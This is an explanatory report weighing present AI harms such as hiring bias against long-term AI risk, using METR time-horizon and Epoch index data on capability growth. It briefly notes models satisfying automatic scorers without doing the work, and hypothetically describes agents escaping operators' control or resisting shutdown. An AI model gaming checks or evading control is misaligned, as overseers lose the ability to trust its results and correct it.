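# Does fast growth in AI capability change the priority of present bias against long-term AI risk?

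## What has to be decided, and what "near-term" and "long-term" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps employers sort job applications, doctors make diagnoses and police forces choose where to patrol, and some of these systems treat some groups of people worse than others. Developers are also building systems that can do far more. For about a decade, people who want to limit the harms of AI have disagreed over whether current or future systems deserve attention first. Fast progress has not settled the disagreement, because some see it as a reason to fix the systems already in use and others see it as a reason to prepare for much more powerful ones.

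Suppose a foundation has ten million dollars to spend over three years and receives three proposals. One applicant would audit the software that local employers use to screen job candidates. Another would train the staff who review that software's rejections. A research group would study how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than any that exist. The money will not fully fund all three, and agreeing that they all matter does not help the foundation decide how to divide it. A legislature with one session and a small committee staff faces much the same choice.

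### The terms of the choice

The audit would look for algorithmic bias, which occurs when an automated system systematically treats a group of people worse without good justification. For example, a screening program is biased in this sense if it marks down graduates of women's colleges even though they do the job as well as anyone. Many people use "bias" more loosely. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe it as any pattern in a system's behaviour that disproportionately favours or disfavours certain people, and add that such patterns can be measured in many ways.

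One of those ways is the US employment test for adverse impact, which compares how often an employer selects members of different groups. A group selected at less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate sets off the flag. Raghavan and Kim (2026), who describe how often designers of fair algorithms fall back on this rule, give an example in which 90% of white applicants and 67% of Black applicants succeed:

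67 ÷ 90 = 0.74, which is below 0.80.

With the white rate at 90%, the threshold is 72%, so five more successful Black applicants in every hundred would clear it. The official text, EEOC (2024), allows exceptions in both directions. If an employer hires nine of ten applicants from one group and seven of ten from another, the ratio is 0.78, but one more hire from the second group would raise it to 0.89, and a gap based on such small numbers may not count. A program that passes 50% of one group and 42% of another has a ratio of 0.84 and is not flagged. But with 100,000 applicants in each group, 8,000 fewer people from the second group would pass, and the agencies may still treat such a gap as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A flag does not prove bias, and the employer can answer it by showing that the procedure is a valid way to choose people for the job.

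The rule's official standing is uncertain. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives the executive branch legal opinions from within the Justice Department, concluded that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that ban, sent a final rule withdrawing the guidelines' interpretive parts for White House review. The commission's agenda projected that the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027. Applicants could still sue under Title VII itself, and Illinois and New Jersey have their own rules that cover AI hiring tools. Auditors can still divide one rate by another if the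 federal guidelines are withdrawn, but the foundation has to guess how many employers will still have a reason to care about the result.

The second proposal would fund human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. A recruiter has this ability if they can see why the software rejected a candidate, have time to read the file and may overrule the result, but not if they just click "confirm" four hundred times a day. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Being aware of the bias may do little to prevent it.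 *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the law concentrates on the firms that supply the systems and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of over-reliance.

Long-term risk, the subject of the research proposal, is very large or irreversible harm from AI much more capable than today's, however soon that AI arrives. For example, operators might be unable to shut down a system that is pursuing an aim they never intended. The gravest cases are called existential risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines these as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including human extinction and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Bristow and colleagues point out that people who work on present harms also use "existential" for dangers that threaten a particular person or community.

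Capability growth is the rise over time in what the best AI systems can do. If the best model could finish a one-hour programming task last year and can finish a two-hour task now, capability has grown. Diffusion is the spread of AI into actual use. A screening program that goes from fifty employers to five thousand with no change to its code has diffused, but its capability is the same. Capability can also grow without much diffusion, as when a laboratory's best model improves greatly but hardly any hospital or town hall uses it.

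Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double when it grows at a constant percentage rate. If the doubling time is *T*, then after a time *t* the quantity is 2^(*t*/*T*) times its starting value. Differences in *T* matter a good deal over the length of a grant. Suppose a model can manage one-hour tasks when the foundation signs its three-year agreements. By the end of the agreements, it can manage eight-hour tasks (one working day) if the doubling time is one year, or 64-hour tasks (eight working days) if it is six months.

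### Four dimensions behind two labels

The foundation's choice is usually described as "near-term" against "long-term". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that these labels, which suggest a choice between dates, combine four different things, all of them matters of degree. Capabilities refers to whether the work concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones. Impacts refers to whether the effects on society come immediately or much further into the future. Certainty is how well anyone understands the problem, and extremity is how large the harm could be.

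Their evidence is how people in the field define the words. Miles Brundage, in a 2017 guide to AI policy work, called issues near-term if society is "grappling with" them today, and long-term if they arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced. His definition of near-term depends on the date, while his definition of long-term depends on the level of technology. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasted immediate challenges with "fairly clear players and parameters" with longer-term concerns that are less certain, so their distinction also depends on how much people know.

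Capabilities and impacts both concern time, so "near" and "long" could refer to either. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity differently, as motives for choosing one kind of work over another. These motives conflict, because people looking for the largest possible harms usually have to accept more speculation. They suspect that this tension, more than timing, drives the split between the camps that Seth Baum named "presentists" and "futurists". The tension shows in Kate Crawford's 2016 charge that fears about superintelligent machines distract from the real problems of AI today. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. He was objecting that nobody could work on the problem productively, which is different from saying that it is far off.

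People who miss the difference end up answering arguments that nobody made. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed this by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would arrive soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the danger now.

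Four problems show how much the labels hide. The placements are judgements, and the certainty column is the easiest to quarrel with.

| Problem | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software passes over qualified applicants from one group | Current | Immediate | High; an auditor can count the rejections | Serious for each person, limited in scale |
| Credit scoring denies one group mortgages, and their children inherit less | Current | Over decades | Mixed; the refusals are countable, the later effects hard to trace | Large in total, partly irreversible |
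| A much more capable AI agent, expected within two years, escapes its operators' control | Advanced | Soon | Low and contested | Very large |
| A government uses far more advanced AI, some decades from now, to make its rule permanent | Very advanced | Distant and lasting | Lowest | Highest |

"Near-term" fits the hiring software and "long-term" fits the permanent regime. The credit-scoring case is harder to label, since the technology is old but the damage continues after the borrower dies. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect this kind of problem, and they ask whether injustices from today's algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality. The escaping agent is also hard to label, since the technology is advanced but the date is early. Bristow and colleagues object to both labels because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future,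 and the difficulty of controlling AI may do significant harm within a decade, if it has not already.

Extremity does not line up neatly with the other dimensions either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, collected estimates of the chance that different types of risk would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. The mean was 12.8% (confidence interval 8.9 to 18.1%) for false or misleading information, which most people would call a present harm. It was 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6%) for competitive dynamics, the pressure on rival developers and states to release unsafe systems. The two intervals overlap widely. These estimates are opinions that no one can check against a record of past catastrophes, but the experts plainly do not assume that a familiar harm must be small.

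Some writers explicitly rank risks by certainty. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a polemical preprint, sorts AI risks by the evidence for them. It classes misaligned superintelligence as hypothetical, with no observed case and a horizon of five to ten years or more. Five years is not remote for a foundation that makes three-year grants, so the low ranking comes from the lack of evidence, not the time horizon.

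The two labels can help divide a budget only if both are first defined along the same dimension, and capability is the most practical one. Near-term problems are then harms from AI systems already in use, here mainly bias and weak human oversight, even if the damage lasts for generations. Long-term risk keeps the meaning given above, even if the AI arrives next year. Modest harms from much more capable systems fit neither category.

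### Two inferences from fast growth

Both sides argue from the speed of AI progress, and each argument is easier to examine step by step. Steps labelled "fact" are claims that evidence could confirm or refute, whether or not they are true. Steps labelled "value" are claims about what matters more.

The argument for repairing present faults runs as follows.

A1. The best AI systems are gaining capability quickly. (Fact)

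A2. As AI becomes more capable, more organisations use it to make or shape decisions about people. (Fact)

A3. Bias and weak oversight carry over into the new uses unless somebody repairs them, so the harm multiplies. (Fact)

A4. Harm that people are suffering now, above all people who are already badly off, has the first claim on the money. (Value)

A5. Repairs work better, or cost less, before the systems have spread than afterwards. (Fact, about timing)

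A6. Therefore the foundation should pay for the audits and the reviewers now.

The rival argument starts from the same place.

B1. The best AI systems are gaining capability quickly. (Fact)

B2. If that continues, developers will build systems that could do very large or irreversible harm, and no reliable way to control them exists yet. (Fact)

B3. Work that begins before such systems exist can make the harm less likely. (Fact)

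B4. Preventing harm on that scale matters more than repairing smaller harms, even though it is less certain to occur. (Value)

B5. Such systems will arrive so soon that work begun later would come too late. (Fact, about timing)

B6. Therefore the foundation should move its money to research on much more capable AI.

A1 and B1 are the same claim, so someone can fully accept it and still have no view on the grant. The arguments differ at the next step, where B2 extrapolates capability growth and A2 moves from capability to diffusion, a separate quantity with its own evidence. An early version of the first argument barely relied on capability growth. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020) opened with alarm at untested technology going into use "at an unrivaled pace" during the pandemic, and focused on how far and how fast the tools were spreading.

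Among the factual premises, B2 probably divides people most. Bristow and colleagues say that how likely uncontrollable AI is may arguably be a root disagreement between the two camps. They describe one camp as expecting that developers will eventually be able to build agents no one can control, and the other as seeing a negligible chance of this in the foreseeable future. Ng's remark about Mars concerns B3, which a person can reject while accepting B2.

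The value premises draw on older moral disagreements. Bristow and colleagues find that work on advanced AI mainly reflects utilitarian values and aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. They find that work on present harms reflects prioritarian or egalitarian values, which direct help to those who carry the heaviest burdens. Many supporters of B4 also hold some form of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Facts still matter to longtermists, though. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that doubts about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can make causes such as poverty and global health relatively more attractive.

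The link between people's values and their positions is looser than this suggests. Someone who cares only about people now alive could accept B4 if the dangerous systems were a few years away, because the victims would include everyone now alive. A longtermist could vote for the audits, reasoning that unfair lending today affects families' wealth a century from now.

Neither argument supports acting now without its premise about timing. Without A5, the foundation could leave the hiring software until the next round of grants and lose nothing by waiting, and without B5, it could deal with today's faults first and turn to advanced AI afterwards. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records two speakers who argue from timing that the danger is distant and severe problems are already here, so the distant danger should not dominate.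 Prunkl and Whittlestone make the converse point that anyone who expects very fast or discontinuous progress within a few years will find preparation much more urgent.

How urgent a measure is depends on its lead time, the time between starting it and its taking effect. Suppose research on control needs four years to produce anything a developer can use. If dangerous systems are ten years away, the foundation can pay for audits in this round and research in the next. If they are five years away, the research has to start within a year, and because grants run for three years, the next round would be too late. A similar calculation applies to A5. If an auditor finds a fault while fifty employers use the program, there are fifty customers to warn, but three years later there may be five thousand.

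## Measure how fast capability is growing

Both arguments start from the claim that the best AI systems are quickly becoming more capable. Much of the evidence for this comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed rating a system by the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The paper called this length the time horizon.

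### How METR builds a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks that a computer can score. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) counts 170 tasks in the first collection, covering software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. A review on emptysqua.re, which has the same title as the METR paper, describes one of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python program by using a graphics chip. A specialist needs about eight hours to do this.

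METR times people with the relevant expertise as they do the tasks. A task's length is the average time of those who succeeded, or METR's estimate if nobody did. METR then runs each AI model on the same tasks and records how often it succeeds. It runs each model about eight times per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the model's horizon and *b* a number that sets how steeply success falls, then:

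chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's values as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two values imply that *b* is about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would finish about 39% of four-hour tasks and would reach 95% only on tasks shorter than four minutes, although the fit is least reliable at that extreme.

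Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) explicitly rules out the common reading of the horizon as the time an agent can work unattended. A model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or run all night and fail at it.

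### The values and the doubling times

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's main values in round figures.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR later estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

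From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is about seven and a half doublings, or one every 4.7 months. The Opus 4.6 horizon is very uncertain, with a METR confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean a doubling every 5.6 months and the high end one every 3.5 months. A large error in one horizon has a much smaller effect on the doubling time, which depends on the logarithm of the horizon and on nearly three years of growth.

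Published doubling times differ mainly because they cover different periods. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and thought the pace might have quickened in 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection to 228 tasks and put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole series, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the current fit since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, also gives four months.

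The 89-day figure deserves the least weight of these because it covers the shortest period and METR calculated it before the correction. Estimates from short periods are generally unstable. For example, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) used the older tasks and estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. The best-supported doubling time is about four months for recent years and about seven months for the longer record.

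The difference between four months and seven grows over two years:

at seven months, 2^(24/7) ≈ 11-fold

at four months, 2^(24/4) = 64-fold

If task length doubled every 89 days, it would grow almost 300-fold in two years. From a starting point of 12 hours, 11-fold growth would lead to tasks of about 130 hours, a little over three working weeks. Growth of 64-fold would lead to 768 hours, or four and a half months of full-time work. These figures assume that growth continues at those rates. The starting point is even less certain than the rate, because the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of 13, while the two rates give results that differ by a factor of six after two years.

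The growth rate also depends on whether models can write out intermediate reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models that must answer immediately. Without CoT, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled only about once a year since 2019. At that pace, it would quadruple in two years.

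### The same progress on a second scale

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, instead combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models, into a single score, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A statistical procedure estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary and is set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which sets out the underlying method, reports a yearly gain of 0.6 units, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

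The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which advises caution about the estimates from before 2023. Epoch AI more recently calculated a linear trend of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40% in October 2024, in METR's series.

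Capability appears to rise by a steady amount on Epoch's scale and to multiply on METR's. The two are compatible, just as each added step in earthquake magnitude multiplies the size of the tremor. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, a gain of 15 points a year means a doubling every four months, and the older rate of 8 points a year means one every seven and a half months. Both results are close to METR's own figures.

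The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence of whether progress is "really" explosive. That depends on what each extra point, or each doubling, lets a model do, and the doublings may not all be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI systems and dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models made most of that easier gain between GPT-4 and o1, so part of the growth in those years may look more impressive than it was.

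Some of the newest figures come from inside the companies. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, a little faster than Epoch's. Anthropic's version has accelerated more. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. They estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

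Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. The estimate also includes unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI), thezvi finds the acceleration convincing but concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a mostly steady pace. The foundation can rely on the public trend when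 it considers the tools employers might buy, but the research group has to allow for the possibility that the best unreleased models are improving faster.

### Exponential growth bias

Many people underestimate how much growth a constant doubling time produces. Suppose a model's horizon grows from one hour to two in four months. Someone who expects it to gain another hour every four months will predict seven hours at the two-year mark, but if it keeps doubling, it will reach 64.

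Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to extend the series by intuition. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help. In studies of Americans in March 2020, however, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that instructions could help. People saw the spread of the coronavirus as roughly linear, and telling them to avoid this mistake raised both their estimates and their support for social distancing.

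Neither study was about AI, and professional AI forecasters know how to compound a growth rate, so their errors have other causes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member abandons the view that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do in February. The forecaster understood doubling but had misjudged the rate. Forecasts can also be too high. Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, overestimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete in real research work by more than a hundredfold. The bias is a good reason for the foundation to write out the calculation, but knowing about the bias doesn't help it choose a growth rate.

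### Weak points in the measurements

METR's trend is least reliable at its most recent end. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 collection, 31 take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and the other lengths are estimates. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks in that range at least once, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that even the enlarged collection was nearly saturated. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, insisted that people should take the warnings about "extremely noisy" results literally.

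New long tasks are expensive to create. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. By the time the tasks are ready, they may be too easy for the latest models.

The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the first collection and 3 hours 34 minutes in the January table, although the model had not changed. *How to game the METR plot* notes that one range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do.

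Another problem is that a model can sometimes satisfy an automatic scoring program without doing the work. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. Counting those runs as failures shortens the measured horizon, especially for the strongest models.

The human times are also questionable because METR's testers were skilled but usually new to the particular code. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* considers dividing the horizons by 5 to 18 to represent an employee who knows the project, which would reduce the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. The gap between newcomers and employees is probably smaller on longer tasks, since newcomers have time to learn the code.

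*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in the human times matter. It is a blog post, and an AI wrote almost all of its code, but the code and METR's data are public. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting the testers' failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger testers on the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

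The gap between success rates has a similar effect. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low success rate for anyone who needs dependable work, and that the graph covers only software. Naam puts Mythos Preview's time horizon at about four hours for 80% success, a quarter of its horizon for 50%. Metavert reports that METR finds nearly the same trend at both rates. If so, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by two doublings, or about eight months at the recent pace. A buyer who needs 99% would wait much longer, but nobody has measured how long.

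### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Witkin's more fundamental objection, in *Against the METR graph*, is that METR's tasks are self-contained, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. On the "messiest" half of the original tasks, which are most like real work, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin also faults METR for using a small and biased sample of human testers. The 30% figure covers models only up to early 2025, so it doesn't show what current models can do. But if models still do much worse on messy tasks than on clean ones, the headline time horizon overstates what they can do at work.

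METR largely accepts the point about realism, and Witkin took his list of unrealistic features from METR's paper. METR replies that models did worse on the messy tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Some of the strongest evidence for the critics also comes from METR. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a small trial in which an agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

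METR's newest work extends the tests to judgement. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America, they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. One new task was to design an evaluation of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

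Records of actual work give a better test, and OpenAI has begun to publish some. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam reads OpenAI's data as evidence that real progress is much slower than METR's trend suggests. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates of these task lengths based on the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

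A rough calculation shows that this conclusion depends heavily on the success rate used. The calculation treats 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths for the two rows and draws METR's kind of curve through the two points for each month. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, at a rate that would double it every year and a half. Two points are too few to determine a curve reliably, and 80% is well outside the range of success rates they cover. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed the kinds of task they gave the agents. Still, the figures are consistent with agents succeeding at long tasks much more often than before while remaining unreliable on short ones.

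Models also had limited success in other tests of practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own workload. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which METR compared AI and human researchers by cost. The task was to shorten the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already shortened many times. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each further 1% reduction. Among six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, the best achieved about 1.5%, and two made no real progress.

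The claim that capability is growing fast still stands. The evidence is strongest for software tasks that a computer can check. METR's doubling times for these tasks hold up in reanalysis, and Epoch's broader index is consistent with them. On messier work, capability is far lower and its growth rate is still disputed. The foundation can therefore accept A1 and B1 for the tasks researchers have tested, but it should not assume that software for judging job applicants improves at the same rate.

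### Capability and harm

Neither scale measures harm, though METR hopes that horizons will give early warning of danger. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* cites METR's conjecture that AI might automate much of AI research at a horizon of tens of hours. That conjecture is about what a capability would make possible. How much damage followed would also depend on who had the system, what they let it do and whether they could stop it.

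Measured capability growth is even more loosely connected to present harms. A hiring program may run on an old model, or on a simple formula that no benchmark covers. Even if its supplier switches to the newest model, that model's ability to complete longer coding tasks would not show whether the program passes 50% of applicants from one group and 42% from another. An auditor has to count how many people it rejects in each group.

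## Judge whether the growth will last and how quickly it reaches users

Both arguments go beyond the measurements, which only run up to the present. B2 assumes that capability will keep growing, and A2 assumes that growing capability leads more organisations to use AI.

B2 requires only that the present trend continue for some years. The phrase "unbounded growth" mixes up this claim with two others, that growth will accelerate and that it has no ceiling. If task length doubled every four months for three more years and then stopped growing, the best systems would still handle tasks 512 times as long as they do now. Acceleration mainly affects B5, because it leaves less time to prepare. Neither argument needs growth without a ceiling, although some supporters of B2 draw curves that rise towards infinity. Critics often object that nothing grows for ever, but to refute B2 they would have to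 show that the ceiling is low.

### Growth curves and ceilings

Let *A* be a system's capability, *A*₀ its starting value and *t* the time since the start. If capability grows at a constant percentage rate *k*, it follows an exponential curve:

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ × e^(*kt*)

Logistic growth begins almost identically but slows as it approaches a ceiling *K*:

*A*(*t*) = *K* ÷ (1 + (*K*/*A*₀ − 1) × e^(−*kt*))

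For faster growth, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) begins with an equation that economists often use, in which the speed of improvement is *k* × *A*^*r*. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, the percentage rate itself keeps rising, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date *D*. With *r* = 2, for example:

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ ÷ (1 − *t*/*D*)

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case like this in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research, running on computers whose speed doubles in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hardly anyone expects speed to actually become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also shows that infinite growth requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink toward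 zero. If every round takes at least a month, for example, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

The next table compares an exponential curve with a logistic one that has the same *k* and starts at 1% of its ceiling.

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential, as % of the ceiling | Logistic, as % of the ceiling | Logistic falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|
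| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 3.6 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 10% |
| 6 | 64 | 39 | 39% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 91% |

The logistic curve is only 10% below the exponential one after 3.6 doublings, which take 14 months at METR's recent pace and 25 months at its older one. Measured time horizons are far too imprecise to reveal a 10% gap. A steady trend therefore shows that the ceiling is not very close, but not whether it is ten times today's level or a million times.

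A large error in estimating the ceiling causes a smaller error in the predicted date of the slowdown. If the ceiling is ten times higher than expected, the slowdown comes 3.3 doublings later, which is about 13 months if each doubling takes four months.

People have wrongly assumed before that rapid growth would continue. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal output and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) cites a 1960 model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026. Population growth has slowed instead, and he quotes a projection that the population will level off at about 11 billion.

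The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that although any single technology levels off, a new one then takes over, so a series of S-shaped curves adds up to lasting exponential growth. AI may have made such a switch in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length and Epoch's index started to rise faster. But one switch is weak evidence that another technique will be ready when this one levels off.

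### What feeds the growth

The inputs developers put into AI are a better guide to the next few years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates for most of the inputs below. The last column also draws on other work discussed in this section.

| Input | Recent growth per year | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | 4 to 5 times | Electricity, chip production, opposition to data centres |
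| Money, measured by AI companies' revenue | About 3 times | Investors losing patience, the size of the economy |
| Staff at leading companies | 2 to 3 times | The supply of skilled people |
| Efficiency of algorithms | About 3 times; some estimates reach 10 | Diminishing returns, too little computing power for experiments |
| Data | No good estimate | The supply of new text, tasks without a quick check |

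An algorithm's efficiency triples when developers need a third of the computing power to reach the same result.

Some of these limits already have an effect. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States. AI companies also rely on investors for much of their spending, and investors can withhold their money. Even with willing investors, spending could not triple every year for long. If it started at 2% of national income, it would exceed the whole of national income within four years. Spending growth would have to slow well before then, though computing power could keep growing for a while if chips became cheaper.

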